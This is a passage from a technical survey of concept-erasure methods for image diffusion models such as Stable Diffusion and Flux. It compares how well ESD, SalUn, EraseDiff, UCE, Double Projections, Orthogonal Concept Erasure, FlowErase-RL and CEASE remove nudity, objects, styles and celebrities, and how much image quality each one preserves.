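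CeFlune runs the model with the target prompt and with an empty one, and records how strongly each linear layer responds at every generation step. It then trains only the layers whose two response curves aren't significantly correlated, using an ESD-style target with extra terms that limit changes in other directions. To erase parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, it trained six layers containing 1% of the model's weights, compared with 40% for SalUn and 76% for ESD.

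Even so, that erasure cut the CLIP score from 25.75 to 19.58. Training few weights is evidently no guarantee of little damage.

### ESD on Flux

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) reports the opposite problem on Flux Schnell, where ESD was too weak. NudeNet's count on the I2P prompts fell by 30%, from 602 to 419, compared with 83% to 84% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Image quality hardly changed, with FID going from 21.98 to 21.60. The lack of guidance could explain the weak erasure, though nobody has isolated its effect.

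With objects, however, ESD harmed the classes it should have preserved about as much as the class it was meant to erase. When it erased each of ten ImageNet classes, the erased class kept 54.8% of its original recognition rate and the other nine kept 55.4%.

ESD's behaviour on version 1.4 is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour on these two models. It is too destructive for some concepts on one, while on the other it erases weakly and also affects concepts it should leave alone.

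### A limit on retention loss

EraseAnything++ resembles EraseDiff with the priorities reversed. EraseDiff starts from the retention gradient and adjusts it until the update makes enough progress on forgetting. EraseAnything++ starts from the forgetting gradient and adjusts it only if the update would raise the retention loss by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta = \nabla\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda\nabla\mathcal{L}_r, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{-\nabla\mathcal{L}_r^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}_f - \varepsilon}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_r\|_2^2}\right\}$$

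The gradients in the EraseDiff example were $(1,0)$ for retention and $(-1,1)$ for forgetting. With the same gradients, a tolerance of 0.1 gives $\lambda = 0.9$ and an update of $(-0.1, 1)$. Per unit of step size, the forgetting loss falls by 1.1 and the retention loss rises by 0.1, whereas EraseDiff lowered the forgetting loss by 0.2 and the retention loss by 0.4. A tolerance of zero would allow no rise in the retention loss, but training could then almost stall when the gradients point in nearly opposite directions.

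For small steps, this also limits the total rise in retention loss over a training run. The limit applies only to the examples used to compute the retention loss, and EraseDiff has the same weakness.

On Stable Diffusion 3, Li and colleagues measured an erasure rate of 62.58% and a CLIP score of 24.47 for EraseAnything++. SalUn did better on both measures. EraseAnything++'s erasure rate was 95.5% for churches but only 29.0% for garbage trucks. The test may be unfair to EraseAnything++, because Fan, Jiang and colleagues built it for Flux and the video model Open-Sora.

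### Edits calculated with a formula

Closed-form methods calculate new weights directly, without training. UCE, which appeared in several of the earlier tests, minimises the sum of two squared errors, one for the concepts to change and one for those to keep. The result is a compromise between the two, so some of the concepts it should preserve can still change.

Double Projections, a method by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, removes the compromise for concepts on a preserved list. It first projects the target's embedding onto a space of safe concepts, which gives a replacement embedding. It then finds a weight change that maps the target to the replacement without affecting any embedding on the list.

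In a two-dimensional example, the weight matrix initially leaves embeddings unchanged. The target is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the only preserved and safe concept is $(1, 0)$. Projecting the target onto $(1, 0)$ gives the replacement $(0.6, 0)$. The edit then sets the second number of every embedding to zero, which sends the target to its replacement and leaves $(1, 0)$ unchanged. It also maps an unlisted concept at $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$, erasing it.

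In practice, preservation isn't perfect even for listed concepts. The text encoder adds information about word positions and mixes the words of a prompt, so the model receives embeddings that differ slightly from those in the list.

On ten object classes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Double Projections lowered recognition of the erased class from 85.9% to 0.8%, while recognition of the other classes fell by 2.4 points. ESD lowered recognition of the erased class to 7.2%, but recognition of the other classes fell by 19.5 points. On Flux, where Double Projections edits the embedding layers, recognition was 1.0% for the erased class and fell by 0.6 points for the others. The list of concepts to preserve covered the classes in the test, so these are best-case results, much like SalUn's on UnlearnCanvas.

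The effectiveness of a formula-based edit may depend heavily on where in a transformer it is applied. Applying UCE to Flux's embedding layers lowered recognition of the target from 90.6% to 23.9%. In Li and colleagues' adaptation to Stable Diffusion 3, UCE raised the erasure rate only from 31.42% to 35.08%.

Orthogonal Concept Erasure rotates the model's weights instead of adding an update to them. Sun and colleagues chose rotation after a small experiment with pictures of cats. Halving the key and value weights barely changed the cat, rotating all the weight vectors in a layer together changed what the model drew, and rotating each vector separately ruined the image. They concluded that concepts depend mainly on the directions of the weight vectors, and image quality on the angles between them. A shared rotation changes the directions but preserves the lengths and the angles. The method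 calculates the rotation that best suppresses the target concepts while keeping a set of other embeddings close to where they were.

It is fast and handles long lists, so ESD is no longer a sensible choice for erasing a long list of names from version 1.4. It erased 100 celebrities from that version in one edit, which took 4.3 seconds of computing. A detector then recognised 3.44% of the targets and 94.42% of other celebrities. ESD took half an hour, and the detector recognised 18.84% of the targets and only 24.16% of the others.

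### Training on rewards

*FlowErase-RL* uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning technique developed for language models. The model generates several images for one prompt, and a program scores each of them. Training then raises the probability of images that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

For nudity, the score is a detector's "neutral" rating minus twice its "sensitive" rating, plus the image's CLIP similarity to a clean version of the prompt. Ratings of 0.9 for neutral and 0.1 for sensitive contribute 0.7 to the score, while ratings of 0.2 and 0.8 contribute −1.4. A second score, used for harmless prompts, is higher for images that match the prompt and resemble a stored reference. Training shifts towards the second score when erasure is going well and back towards the first when it slips.

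| Model | Exposed body parts, before and after | FID, before and after | CLIP score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 602 → 53 | 21.98 → 21.27 | 31.33 → 32.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 743 → 29 | 34.86 → 56.38 | 33.11 → 28.35 |

The higher CLIP score on Flux is weak evidence of better prompt-following, because CLIP similarity was part of the reward and some of the training prompts came from COCO, the source of the test captions. The stable FID is more convincing. Of the 602 original detections, 389 were feet, armpits and bellies. The other 213 fell by 87%, to 28. Among these, detections of male genitalia rose from 4 to 11, though NudeNet often produces false positives for this category.

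On version 1.4 the same method did serious damage, which *FlowErase-RL* tentatively attributes to the model's smaller size. EraseDiff had reduced the same starting count of 743 to 28 in an early run, and in its developers' main test FID rose by only about one point. The two teams measured FID differently, but the gap is wide enough that EraseDiff is probably the better choice for removing nudity from version 1.4.

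### Do the reruns agree with earlier figures?

The newer papers also test ESD and SalUn again on version 1.4. ESD's average results for objects are close to those its developers reported. The developers found that 12.6% of images still showed the erased class and that the other classes lost 15.0 points, while Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured 7.2% and 19.5 points.

This agreement does not hold for single classes, so a ranking based on one object class means very little. ESD's developers saw the most damage to other classes after erasing the French horn and little after erasing the golf ball. In the rerun, erasing the golf ball did the most damage, with a loss of 28.2 points. The share of churches still recognised after ESD also varies, at 54.2% in its developers' test, 27.0% in Li and colleagues', 4.0% in Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' and 1.4% in the SalUn paper.

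In tests by Li and colleagues, SalUn erased less than its developers had reported. The developers' average was 99.82% over ten classes, while the newer figures for four of those classes average 88.5%. Li and colleagues used varied prompts written by ChatGPT instead of one fixed phrase, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

Damage to the styles of similar artists is more consistent. After ESD erased Van Gogh, a classifier's recognition rate for five other painters fell from 93.8% to 63.0%, while unrelated objects were unaffected. Amara and colleagues had found a similar loss for artists whose styles resemble the erased artist's.

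Published training times differ more than the other results. Li and colleagues needed 3.45 hours for ESD and 5.03 hours for SalUn, while Chen and colleagues needed seven to eight minutes for each. The two groups used different hardware and settings, so users can't reliably predict their own training times from these figures.

### A hundred erasures in a row

A company that receives removal requests over several years can't erase everything in one edit. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one after another, starting each edit from the previously edited model. The table lists their results alongside the CLIP scores Sun and colleagues measured after erasing 100 celebrities at once. SPEED is another closed-form method, and CEASE is Wu, Lu and colleagues' extension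 of it.

| Method | CLIP score, all at once | CLIP score, in sequence | Erased celebrities recognised, in sequence | Other celebrities recognised, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.56 | 26.52 | 88.0% | 70.6% |
| ESD | 25.97 | 21.96 | 23.0% | 12.9% |
| UCE | 25.23 | 13.15 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPEED | 26.29 | 22.14 | 0.3% | 54.4% |
| CEASE | Not tested | 26.24 | 3.5% | 65.9% |

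The two studies used different celebrity detectors, but their CLIP scores for the original model are almost the same. With ESD, UCE and SPEED, erasing concepts in sequence damaged everyday images far more than erasing them all at once. RECE, another closed-form method that both teams tested, ruined the model either way. After 100 rounds of ESD, the erased celebrities were easier to recognise than the ones it should have kept. With 100 objects and characters, ESD left 28.9% of the targets and 27.7% of the others recognisable, so the erasure was hardly selective. UCE scored perfectly on the targets only because it had ruined the model.

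Wu, Lu and colleagues explain how closed-form edits cause the damage. Each edit adds a matrix $\Delta_i = \alpha_i\beta_i^\top$ to the weights. For a prompt embedding $c$, $\beta_i^\top c$ sets how strongly the prompt triggers the edit, and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which the edit pushes the output. If 100 edits each shift the output for an unrelated prompt by 0.01, the total shift is 1 when they all push in the same direction and 0.1 when their directions are at right angles to one another.

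The edits interfere because they all map their targets to the same replacement, "person", so any prompt whose embedding overlaps with "person" can trigger many edits at once. They also interfere because their output directions overlap. CEASE therefore prevents any edit from changing the model's response to "person", and when it detects interference, it removes the main directions of past edits from the new edit.

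The first rule accounts for most of the improvement. Adding it alone to SPEED raised the CLIP score from 22.14 to 26.23 and recognition of the other celebrities from 54.4% to 65.2%. Adding the second rule as well raised these to 26.24 and 65.9%.

CEASE's tests cover only the Stable Diffusion family and don't include SalUn or EraseDiff. On UnlearnCanvas, SalUn lost a good deal of accuracy after erasing six styles and EraseDiff collapsed at the third, so neither seems likely to handle a hundred.
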